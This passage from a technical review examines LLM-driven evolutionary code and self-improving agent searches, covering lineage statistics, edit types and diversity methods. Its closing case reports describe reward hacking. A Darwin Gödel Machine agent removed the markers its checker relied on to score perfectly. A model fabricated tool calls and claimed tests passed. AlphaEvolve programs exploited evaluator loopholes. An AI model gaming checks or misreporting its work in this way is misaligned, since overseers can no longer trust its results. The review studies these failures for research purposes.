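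| B1 | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 33 of 60 | 0.55 |
| B2 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 |

Under DGM's rule, A would be 2.8 times as likely as B to become the next parent, even though A already has more children. HGM would favor B. Early in a search, when τ is close to 1, HGM draws a number for A from Beta(11, 21) and one for B from Beta(37, 35). A's number is higher only about one time in 20, and less than 1% of the time with half the budget left. HGM draws for all six agents, however, and B2 is the most likely to be chosen.

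### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the exact CMP of every agent could act as a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is beneficial. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
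- The search for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) give the proof in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper. They restrict the Gödel machine to choosing between an agent and its newest child. The machine keeps one of them, modifies it, and never returns to the other. The final agent must then belong to the clade of the agent it keeps, so that agent's CMP equals the expected final result of keeping it. Always keeping the agent with the higher CMP is therefore the best available choice.

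The theorem does not cover HGM's estimate. A clade's pass rate so far can differ greatly from the expected quality of its best future member. HGM also differs from the machine in the proof because it can return to any agent in the tree. The theorem makes CMP a reasonable target, but experiments are needed to test whether HGM's estimate predicts good descendants.

### Correlations with later productivity

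To find out, Wang and colleagues looked back over completed searches. They took the best score that any of an agent's descendants achieved as its actual productivity, leaving out the agent's own score. They then correlated this target with the measure that each system uses to choose parents. DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a 2025 system by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues that always modifies its best agent so far, both rely on an agent's own score. The weighted correlations give more influence to agents whose estimates rest on more tests:

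| Correlation | DGM | SICA | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.285 | 0.444 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.406 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.383 | 0.274 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.357 | 0.274 | 0.873 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's own score is a weak predictor of how well its descendants perform and that the clade estimate is much better. The correlations for DGM and SICA are positive, so good parents did tend to have better descendants, but both correlations rest on very few agents. SICA tests each agent on all 60 SWE-bench tasks and ran into repeated errors after 360 tests, so its tree held about six agents. A correlation of 0.444 among six agents is compatible with almost any true value. DGM's 800 tests were enough to fully test only about 13 agents. Test noise would also weaken these correlations even if inheritance were strong.

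### Whether the estimate and the target share data

An agent's clade includes its best descendant, so the ordinary estimate contains some of the same test results as the target. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by removing the agent's own tests and every test from the branch containing the best descendant. For agent A in the example, the target is A1's score of 0.30 and the estimate uses only A2's score of 0.20, so the two share no test results.

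The correction leaves nothing to count for agent B, because its only branch contains the best descendant. The published formula then gives zero divided by zero, so agents with a single child presumably drop out of the calculation. In a tree of 55 agents, at most 27 can have two or more children. Some of these also share a best descendant, since one agent can be the best descendant of its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent.

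The correction also creates a correlation between the estimate and the target. Because the target is the highest score among the descendants, no score left in the estimate can exceed it. In a simple example, many agents have two children each, parents pass on nothing, and all the children's scores are independent draws from the same bell curve. The higher score in each pair becomes the target and the lower one becomes the estimate. The two would still have a correlation of 0.47, because whenever the lower score is high, the other must be higher.

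HGM's unweighted correlation of 0.512 on SWE-bench is barely above 0.47. The other three correlations exceed it by more, so they are better evidence that branches of the same clade resemble one another. But 0.47 is only a rough baseline, since real clades are larger and more uneven than pairs. Shuffling the scores among the agents in the actual trees and recalculating the correlations would give a better one. The correlations for DGM and SICA have no such built-in link, because an agent's own score can be higher than any descendant's, so the table overstates HGM's advantage.

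The order in which tests finish may add to the problem. HGM runs many tests in parallel, and easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents succeeded on their first ten tasks and then did much worse. This bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but the average agent took only about 15. Since the formula for the target sets no minimum number of tests, some of the "best" descendants may have been agents that had mostly faced easy tasks.

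### Accuracy and computing time

Wang and colleagues also compared the final agents. On each benchmark, both systems started from the same agent and ran 800 tests with the same models:

| System | SWE-bench accuracy | CPU-hours | Polyglot accuracy | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

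HGM leads in accuracy by two tasks on each benchmark, with 34 against 32 out of 60 on SWE-bench and, judging by the percentages, 18 against 16 out of 59 on Polyglot. Differences this small could easily be chance. The savings in computing time are much larger, but they may also come from HGM's practice of stopping tests of weak agents early and starting a new job as soon as a processor is free. The comparison changes both of these along with the choice of parents, so it can't show how much the clade estimate contributed.

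In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, another team (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later ran HGM with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and compared it with a new system. The new system keeps HGM's method of choosing parents and changes only what the parent sees when it modifies itself and how test tasks are chosen. In HGM, the parent works from the log of one failed task. In the new system, it can also compare its logs from two tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. With 200 tests and 24 modifications each, HGM raised accuracy on the Polyglot subset from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the new system raised it to 93.2%. On SWE-bench, HGM raised accuracy from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the new system raised it to 78.3%.

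Better information for the modifier therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, even though the rule for choosing parents stayed the same. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of repeated runs. When they removed the comparison between lineages, their system scored only 74.6% on Polyglot, below plain HGM, although it still had the other new source of information. Either that information lowers the score when used alone, or results vary by several points from run to run.

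### Retained parents in a search for training methods

A larger set of parents comes from a search over training algorithms. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with GRPO, a common way of training language models with rewards, and had a language model propose changes to it. They evaluated 64 algorithms by using each to train a small model and testing that model on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO scored 47.8 overall, and the best new algorithm scored 52.5.

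The search kept three parents in each of 21 rounds, and descendants were available for 62 of these 63 decisions. In 43 cases, at least one descendant scored higher than the parent. The median gain was 2.6 points. When Xia and colleagues compared parents from the same round, the weaker parent had the stronger best descendant in 26 of 50 pairs. In one round, an algorithm that scored 44.2 led to the eventual winner, while the descendants of another that scored 47.3 never scored above 48.4.

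The figure of 43 out of 62 is weaker evidence of inheritance than it may seem. If a parent and two descendants all had unrelated scores from the same distribution, at least one descendant would beat the parent two times out of three, or about 41 times out of 62. With more descendants, the rate would be higher. One algorithm can also count as the successful descendant of several parents in its line.

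In pairs of retained parents, the one with the better score had the better line about half the time, as expected by chance. Scores may still be useful for choosing parents from the whole archive. The search also considered diversity and a prediction of how much an algorithm's descendants would improve on it. A low-scoring algorithm usually had to look promising on one of these measures to be kept, which weakens the link between score and success among the retained parents. The highest-scoring parent did have the best line in 10 of the 21 rounds, compared with about seven expected from a random choice among three, but that difference could also be chance.

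Noise makes the ranking of the parents less certain. Two of the benchmarks have 30 problems each, and each counts for 20% of the overall score, so one problem on either changes the overall score by 0.67 points. Xia and colleagues describe their figures as retrospective evidence, not controlled evidence of cause.

In a search for scientific equations, inheritance appeared weak even at the level of individual terms. Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, tracked the terms in formulas that a language model proposed to fit data. Useful terms survived only weakly from one generation to the next, while terms of little value accumulated. Showing the model the selected parents also brought no clear benefit. With 100 model calls per run, searches with and without parents each solved 16 of 75 cases.

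Li also found that runs with better first proposals were more likely to succeed. When a successful run was paired with a failed one, the successful run had the better first proposals about 96% of the time. This may not be evidence of strong heredity, because the 75 cases came from 25 problems of different difficulty. An easy problem produces good first proposals and good final formulas even if the final formulas inherit nothing from the first proposals.

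### Reading the Darwin Gödel Machine's tree

In DGM's main run on SWE-bench, the best agent's lineage dipped twice, at iterations 4 and 56, when a child scored below its parent. Descendants of these weaker children later beat every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that mediocre variants can lead to better ones. The experiment that always chose the best agent as parent is stronger evidence for that claim, because the tree shows only that such a route existed. To learn whether dips are useful, you would have to count how many other agents scored below their parents and never produced strong descendants.

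Test noise may also explain part of the dips, since a child that inherits all the ability of a parent with a luckily high score will tend to score lower.

The same tree has a large cluster of descendants around agent 24, which gained the ability to replace individual passages of text. This ability may have made later improvements easier. But the search also favored agents with high scores, so agent 24 would have had many chances to reproduce even if its children were no better than those of other agents.

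In the full system, 41 of 80 copies (51.3%) survived. Only 26 of 80 (32.5%) survived in the version without an archive, and the same number survived in the version where the original agent made every change.

The archive's admission test could select for the ability to reproduce by favoring agents whose copies stay functional. But the version without an archive also discarded agents that could not edit code, and its survival rate was low, so this filter alone was not enough to keep survival high. The full system's rule for choosing parents also weakens the advantage of agents whose copies stay functional.

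Evolved agents may be better modifiers, breaking their own code less often. This would explain why copies fared worse when the original agent made every change. It could also explain the low rate without an archive, because that search didn't favor agents with higher scores and its modifiers may never have become much better than the original. Choosing parents by score can improve modifiers indirectly if scoring well and modifying code draw on the same skills.

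A gap of 41 to 26 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if all 160 attempts in a comparison were independent. They were not, because children of the same parent share its flaws and one bad editor can ruin a whole series of copies. Each version also ran only once on SWE-bench.

Better modifiers seem the most likely explanation, but this cannot be confirmed from the totals alone. If modifiers improved, the survival rate should have risen during the run and differed between clades. Researchers could test this by having the original agent and an evolved agent each attempt the same list of changes to the same code. Reliably detecting a difference between 32.5% and 51.3% would take about 100 attempts per agent.

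### Three things that a lineage can pass on

Family trees don't distinguish between three traits that offspring may inherit separately: the score, the ability to produce good offspring, and the ability to produce working offspring.

CMP combines the first two. If an agent with a score of 0.60 could only make exact copies of itself, its CMP would be 0.60. That is higher than the CMP of an agent that scores 0.30 and whose descendants eventually reach 0.55, even though only the weaker agent improves its descendants. Xia and colleagues' search therefore predicts gains instead. It measures how far the best descendants exceed their parent and gives less weight to gains that take more generations. This comes closer to measuring the ability to produce good offspring, but noise creates a new bias, because a parent with an unluckily low score will seem to have improved its children. The hyperagent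 transfer experiment separated the two traits more cleanly by moving the part that modifies code without the part that solves tasks.

A lineage whose members score well can still end if they produce no working offspring. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) counts working offspring directly. Each language model writes programs, called genomes, that can develop into new models. The researchers followed one lineage for three generations and had each model write 20 genomes. Of the 60 genomes, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 contained copying errors, all of them lethal. One error changed the name under which a new model was saved, so the system meant to run it could not find it.

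Since no change survived in that lineage, it couldn't show whether changes are inherited. The researchers added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores, to the original genome. One surviving mutant had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its children had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children. A trait can thus pass to every descendant without affecting the number of working offspring.

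Agents that edit their own code can accumulate similar baggage. Wang and colleagues found that many HGM agents saved a record of their changes in a file within their own code, and that their descendants edited this file and recorded those edits too. Wang and colleagues suggest that this history might encourage agents to think further ahead, but they did not test whether it helps.

### Why a family tree cannot give a clean heritability

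The records of a search violate the assumptions of the breeder's equation in several ways, so using it to calculate heritability from parents' and children's scores may be unreliable.

Variants do not have equal opportunities to reproduce. HGM allocates more children to clades that have done well, and a larger family is more likely to include an exceptional member. Suppose children's scores vary with a standard deviation of five points and do not depend on their parents. The best of two children will be about 2.8 points above average, and the best of ten about 7.7 points. If high-scoring parents have ten children and low-scoring parents have two, the high scorers will seem to pass on an advantage of nearly five points. Comparing the children's average scores instead of their best scores avoids this problem, but leaves out parents that had no children.

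Missing variants can also distort the result. In DGM's archive, a parent whose children usually break may look excellent if the two that survive happen to score well.

Agents can also resemble each other for reasons other than recorded parentage, such as sharing base models or test tasks. In Liu and colleagues' system, an agent can learn from the log of an agent in another lineage, but the tree records only one of the two as the child's parent. A calculation based on that tree would count an idea that came from elsewhere as inherited from the recorded parent.

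Controlled experiments can remove most of these problems. For example, the main experiment in *Lineage Is Memory* ran every combination of inheritance and feedback ten times, so the search's selections did not affect how many attempts each condition got. Such controls are rare. Yang and Shi separately audited 27 systems that evolve configurations or code for recommendation and ranking, and found that none had been compared, on an equal budget, with a random search or with one that always restarts from the original.

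A direct measurement in self-editing agents would start with a random sample of 20 agents, including poor ones, from a finished archive. Each agent would attempt five modifications. Researchers would count every failure and test all working children and their parents on new tasks. Comparing the families would give separate estimates of how closely children's scores follow their parents', how much children improve, and how many of them work. With 100 attempts, the experiment would cost roughly as much as one full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

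## Search traces: what kinds of variation language models produce

A family tree shows which variants had successful descendants, but not what changed between parent and child. A search trace also records the code of every program, the prompt that led to it and the rejected attempts. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) introduced EvoTrace, a dataset of traces from 121 runs. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA) and five language models on 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical problems such as circle packing, and ten are programming-contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 programs. A companion package, EvoReplay, can rerun a recorded step or change one part of it.

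These searches evolved ordinary programs rather than agents. They show how language models vary code in general, not how an agent varies its own.

### Nine kinds of edit

After reading a sample of edits, Pelleriti and colleagues settled on nine types:

| Edit type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings | A slightly different step size |
| Local refinement | A detail inside an existing routine | A bonus for positions near the edge |
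| Architectural change | The core method | A formula in place of a scan through many options |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones | An extra kind of move in a search |
| Efficiency | The same result at lower cost | A partial sort in place of a full one |
| Bug fix | A defect | A check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | A part disappears | No final optimization phase |
| Refactor | Layout, but not behavior | A definition moved to an earlier line |
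| External dependency | An imported library | A switch to the numerical library JAX |

A language model then labeled every edit, and 67.4% received more than one label. To check the labels, the first author classified 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of these edits, and agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The comparison failed for only one type, external dependency.

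Tuning was the most common type of edit, but three rarer types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed a library, 1.61 times as high for efficiency changes and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. If other edits had a 20% chance of raising the score, these three types would have chances of about 47%, 29% and 28%.

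The odds do not show that a new library or method caused the gain. The highest figure comes from only 104 edits, and the model labeled this type of edit least reliably. Some gains may also come from repairing a broken parent. In the published example of a new library, the score rose by 0.991 when the model replaced what was apparently a placeholder comment with more than 100 lines. Refactoring should not change what a program does, but in the refactoring example, moving a definition to an earlier line raised the score by 9,248 points, probably because the parent had failed to compile.

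Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most gains come from a small set of edit types that the search seldom tries, but their figures better support the narrower claim that these types succeed more often per attempt. Tuning, the most common edit type, was also 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits. It must therefore have played a part in more new best scores than any other type.

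### Deleted code that returns

Pelleriti and colleagues noticed in the traces that deleted lines often reappeared later. They compared each added line with the lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and in the median run about 30% of added lines matched. Deleted lines typically returned after five iterations. In one run, the model replaced the constant 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored 0.99992 a few iterations later, deleted it again and restored it again.

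A child cannot have inherited an added line directly, because the parent lacks it. The model either wrote the line again because it tends to write such code, or copied it from another program in the prompt. In both cases, the line is new relative to the parent but had already appeared in the lineage.

The figure of 30% overstates exact repetition. The paper's summary describes the lines as identical to deleted ones, but according to its appendix, the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. Common lines, such as a lone closing bracket, may match by coincidence. The rate rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, but a lineage accumulates deleted lines to match as it goes on, so the rate would rise somewhat even if the model's habits stayed the same.

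The editing format affects how much of this recycling is tuning. When DeepSeek's reasoning model edited individual passages on one contest problem, 20% of its code changes were old lines brought back with new numbers. The share was only 2% when it rewrote whole programs.

### Mutation without selection

Repetition could result from selection, which keeps drawing parents from the same few successful programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested what happens without selection. At each step, a language model received one program and wrote a changed version, which became the next parent however well it worked. In terms of the Price equation, only transmission could change the programs.

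The programs were written in a small language for steering a simulated agent around a grid, with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as whether there is a wall ahead. Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs appeared in 300 steps. They also counted different structures, treating two programs as the same if they differed only in details such as left or right.

Random mutation, as used in traditional genetic programming, visited about 143 different structures in each chain. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited fewer than 20 in 87% of its 150 chains. One published chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. The small size of the language cannot explain this repetition, because random mutation kept finding new structures in the same language.

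The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, about as many as random mutation, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. Each average covers 30 chains, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers could not easily predict which of their 50 instructions would keep a chain exploring, because similar wordings sometimes had very different effects.

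Variety differed between models as well. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single structure in its least varied chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 225. Reasoning also increased variety in the Gemini model. These comparisons are less certain because each model ran only once with each of four instructions.

The experiment shows that the model and its prompt alone can produce sameness. The problem is probably smaller in full systems, which usually show the model several earlier programs and their scores. Gurkan and colleagues did not measure what the programs did, so more structures are not necessarily better.

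### Short lineages

In EvoTrace, the best program in a run was a median of six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems. More than 90 of the roughly 100 programs in a typical run were therefore not ancestors of the best program. Pelleriti and colleagues say most of the budget went to dead branches.

Short lineages are not evidence of weak inheritance, however. Suppose a search chose every parent at random from all earlier programs. A program created at iteration t would then have an average depth of

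1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t.

The winner typically appeared around iteration 75 on mathematical tasks and iteration 49 on contest problems. For these iterations, this formula gives depths of 4.9 and 4.5, close to those observed, so any branching search of this length would probably have short lineages. Programs on dead branches may also have contributed ideas through the prompt.

A short lineage limits how many changes can accumulate. A winning program that is only four edits from the starting program cannot have come from many small inherited improvements. If it differs greatly from the starting program, the model must have written large parts of it in a few edits.

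### Replaying a breakthrough

Pelleriti and colleagues then asked whether a successful step would succeed again. They selected 36 steps, nearly all recorded as new best scores, and gave a language model each step's original prompt ten more times. For the median step, all ten replies were working programs, but none was identical to the original. The new programs scored a median of 76% of the original's score.

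The researchers interpret this as a sign that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. But a replay can recover 76% of the score and none of the gain. If a parent scored 0.90 and its successful child 1.00, a replay that scored 0.76 would be worse than the parent. One published case, on a problem in mathematical analysis, reached 96% of the original score, yet the researchers classify it as a return to the parent's level. Replays of one circle-packing step recovered almost the full score, but half the replays of another failed the evaluator.

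The replay test shows that the model could have written many other programs from the same prompt. It cannot separate the lineage's contribution from the model's, because every replay includes the same parent. Repeating the test with a different parent, or with none, would show how much the parent matters.

### Parameter search on a single program

Much of a program's score may depend on constants such as step sizes and the number of restarts. To measure this, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and kept their structure fixed. A language model chose up to eight adjustable constants in each program and proposed a range for each constant. An automatic search then tried 24 combinations of values in each program. The first eight were random, and the other 16 came from Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict which values are worth trying next.

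Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score from the entire run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run on a Heilbronn triangle problem reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. Oved and colleagues found evolution's clearest lead over independent sampling on a Heilbronn problem too, and part of that lead may have come from gradually tuning constants along a lineage.

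The test suggests that the later iterations in these runs added little that parameter search could not supply more efficiently. It is weaker evidence about where the programs' structure came from, since the tuned programs were products of the search. Tuning the starting programs the same way would show how much the structural changes had contributed. The published results omit the comparison with the final best for 21 of the 36 programs, so the result of 13 out of 15 may not be typical.

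### Language models as variation operators

If much of the variation comes from the model, the choice of model should affect the search even when everything else stays the same. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a Grenoble team unconnected with the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared 15 models in an identical loop on eight tasks, including planning short routes between cities, writing prompts and finding equations. Each model ran twice on each task, for 30 generations of ten offspring. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the differences in how they searched are still informative.

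Models that did well without search tended to finish with better results, but some with similar initial ability finished with very different results. How often a run set a new best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as initial ability did. This is partly circular, because a run that keeps improving will usually end with a high score.

The rate at which offspring beat their own parents was a more useful measure. Models with a higher rate reached better final scores, even after the researchers controlled for initial ability and the size of the changes. Larger changes were associated with worse results, but this relationship almost disappeared once the analysis included the rate of improvement over parents. Large changes seem to have hurt mainly because they improved on the parent less often.

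Novelty alone did not predict success. On a 60-city route problem, Mistral 7B kept producing routes unlike earlier ones without making them much shorter, while Gemini 1.5 Pro searched a smaller region of possible routes and kept improving. Unusual offspring were more likely to beat the best solution so far when the rest of their generation were similar to one another.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues let a model that seldom improved on its parents write some of the offspring. Results on route planning and bin packing got worse as it wrote more of them, with a weaker effect on prompts. The replacement model had similar initial ability, but it may have differed in other ways. All the searches also drew parents only from the top fifth of the population, which favors steady refinement and gives unusual variants little time to prove useful.

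### Ways to keep a population varied

Systems can reject repetitive programs before testing them. In *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an embedding model converts the editable code of each new program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs have similar lists. The system compares this list with those of other programs on the same island. If the highest cosine similarity exceeds 0.95 (the maximum is 1), a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it is not, the system discards it without evaluating it.

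On circle packing, Lange and colleagues found that filtering by similarity alone gave substantially better results than no filter, and that adding a language model's judgment helped little. They plot the difference as a curve but don't give its size in the text. The filter compares whole programs, so it cannot prevent a deleted line from returning in a program that is otherwise different. Pelleriti and colleagues observed deleted code returning in all four frameworks in EvoTrace, including ShinkaEvolve.

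Another defense is to use several base models. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, tested this on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer. Their search sorted programs into a MAP-Elites grid by memory use and by a combination of length and survival time. Four different models, each running its own search and sharing its best programs, filled 80.6% of the cells. Four copies of the same model filled 59.0%, and a single search filled 63.0%. All three made about the same number of model calls.

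Running searches in parallel therefore did not increase coverage, but mixing models did. In the four-model group, 42% to 48% of the programs a search received from the others filled cells that were empty in its own grid. In groups that ran copies of one model, 9% to 35% did. Each model seems to have regions it rarely reaches on its own.

This is compatible with the Grenoble team's finding that mixing models did harm. The Grenoble team wanted one high-scoring solution, and the model they added was poor at refining solutions, whereas Donaghy and Rastogi wanted to fill a grid with many kinds of program. However, Donaghy and Rastogi's results come from one game, and their table and figure are inconsistent about whether the mixed group also had the best total quality.

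ShinkaEvolve can learn which language models to favor during the search. It records how far each model's programs exceed the higher of the parent's score and the starting program's score, gives extra weight to large gains, and uses the more successful models more often. The models act as variation operators, so the search selects among operators that are not part of any variant. On circle packing, this method beat both a single model and a fixed mixture, although Lange and colleagues call its advantage over the fixed mixture "slight" in one place and "significant" in another.

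### Sharing changes between lineages

Diversity in an archive is of little use if a good idea stays in a lineage that has no further success. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let self-editing agents learn from each other. The system picks two parents at a time, based on each agent's score multiplied by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those solved by the four agents most like it. Before modifying its own code, each parent sees both parents' code changes and logs from a task that each failed. This loosely resembles the way bacteria exchange genes without reproducing.

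Weng and colleagues compared this system with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that created the same number of agents with the same models. Group evolution reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7%, and 88.3% on Polyglot, against 68.3%. They traced nine useful tools through both searches. The best agent from group evolution had eight of them, and the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. The other four had also appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent.

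The tools are better evidence for sharing than the final scores, because the two systems also chose parents differently and no experiment tested sharing and parent selection separately. Weng and colleagues also note that their best agent drew on 17 ancestors rather than nine, but a child with two recorded sources tends to have more ancestors than a child with one, even if it uses nothing from the second.

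A smaller experiment shows the effect of sharing more directly. The researchers put a fault into an agent's code and paired the agent with a working one. Paired agents repaired the fault in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for agents that worked alone. The exact figures are uncertain because each method had only five trials, but repairs always took at most two rounds with sharing and at least four without it. An agent that receives code changes from a working relative may recover something its own lineage has lost.

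### Testing a change before submitting it

In most of these systems, the model gets no feedback on a change until the evaluator scores it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assigns each island a persistent agent that keeps a memory of earlier attempts and can run up to ten experiments before submitting a program. The programs go into a MAP-Elites archive, and islands exchange good ones.

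The researchers compared this system with an identical one whose agents could not run experiments, and with OpenEvolve. In one task, a program packs items into bins as they arrive, and its result is the percentage of bins used above a theoretical minimum. In the other, it decides which job a machine should do next, and its result is the average delay relative to a reference rule. Lower is better in both. The evaluator's test cases were hidden, so agents had to invent their own. Each range covers the averages for three language models, with five runs per model:

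| Measure | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess bins | 3.4–4.5% | 5.5–6.3% | 5.5–6.1% |
| Relative delay | 0.82–0.85 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Cost per run | $0.60–4.48 | $0.10–0.56 | $0.48–3.06 |

Experiments improved the average result with every model on both tasks, and five of the six differences were statistically significant. The gains also held on new test cases. Persistent memory alone did not clearly help, since the system without experiments was no better than OpenEvolve. Runs with experiments cost about 2.5 to 13 times as much, but the bin-packing results were better even at equal cost. On job scheduling, experiments helped only with a larger budget.

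One agent began bin packing by generating 400 sequences of items and measuring where the standard rule wasted space. Bins with too little room for any further item accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent used these data to estimate how much space a bin with a given amount of room left would eventually waste. It then wrote a rule that puts each item where it most reduces this expected waste, adjusted the rule on its own sequences and submitted it. This first submission reduced the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

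This rule depended on measurements that the agent had made, so the model did not simply recall a finished answer. The idea also did not come from a long lineage, because its parent was the starting program. Experiments therefore give a search a source of new information besides inherited code and the base model's existing knowledge.

The family tree doesn't show some of the selection, because the archive contains only the program that an agent submits and not the drafts it discarded.

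In a second study, Peng and colleagues asked the systems to recover 12 scientific equations from data. The agents with experiments recovered 11, some with negligible extra terms, while those without recovered six. The agents with experiments also made far fewer submissions (316 versus 3,988) and cost about half as much. However, each system ran only once per equation, and the agents could examine the same data the evaluator used.

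### Open-ended search or an early plateau

Researchers call a search open-ended if it can keep producing designs that are new and worth building on. The traces show early plateaus more often than this kind of progress. Under most of Gurkan and colleagues' instructions, new programs became rare after the first 50 to 100 steps. In the Grenoble study, new best scores came mostly in the early generations. On EvoTrace's contest problems, half of the runs had found their best program by about the midpoint. "Best" here refers to scores on public tests, which did not always carry over to private tests.

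The plateau is not universal. On the mathematical tasks, the median run found its best program three-quarters of the way through, so Pelleriti and colleagues' description of a jackpot followed by a flat line fits the contest problems better. Some instructions and models sustained structural variety for all 300 steps. But producing new structures is not enough to make a search succeed, as Mistral 7B's varied but unsuccessful routes show, and late gains may come from little more than better constants. Runs of 100 iterations are too short to show what a search would do over thousands.

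The starting programs can also narrow a search. When Lange and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve strong existing programs for ten contest problems, it improved the programs' scores by about 2.3% on average, but the new programs stayed close to the old methods.

Gideoni and colleagues call current systems a "confined form of open-endedness", because people still decide what the program may search over and how the evaluator scores it. For example, the researchers themselves came up with the restatement of the mathematical problem that had helped every method.

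## Case reports: variants that raised the score without doing the task

People write the evaluators, and a search can exploit mistakes in them. Inspecting a single case can prove that this happened and show how the exploit worked, but not how common exploits are, because researchers publish only the ones they notice, and suspiciously good scores are the easiest to notice.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

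The best-documented case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote made-up tool calls and results as plain text instead of using its tools. In one log, the model listed six tests as passed, although it had run none of them. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve agents that would prevent this.

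Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool calls, and only then up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across tasks, so it ranged from 0 to 2. An agent with two points on two tasks and one on the third would score 1.67.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its record of every real call. A model that imitated this record in its own text would tend to copy the markers too, so a marker in that text revealed an invented call. The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves, but they had instructions not to change the markers.

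The search ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use so the agent could better detect invented calls. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting the invented text. Zhang and colleagues consider this an honest but partial solution.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The agent could not edit the checking code, but it could change the record that the code relied on. The second modification removed the markers from that record and logged tool calls in a different format. The checker then had nothing to detect even if the model invented tool calls, and the underlying problem remained.

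### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

AlphaEvolve's programs cannot edit their evaluator either, but the evaluator has to process whatever they return. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One participant described a program that created its own type of list and redefined its length, so an evaluator that checked the length could get a false value. Another said that often, when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call such exploits frequent but do not give a count.

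*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, explains several exploits in more detail. One problem concerns graphs (networks of points joined by lines). Each density of connections has a minimum possible density of triangles, and these minimums form a known curve. AlphaEvolve had to approximate the curve with 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point using its two densities, joined the 100 points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better scores to smaller areas.

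The flaw was that parts of the true curve bulge upward. A straight line between two points on such a part runs below the curve, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the resulting area was smaller than the theoretical minimum. The researchers then replaced the straight lines with a boundary that cannot fall below the true curve. It runs level to the left of each point and rises with a slope of 3 to the right. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct solution.

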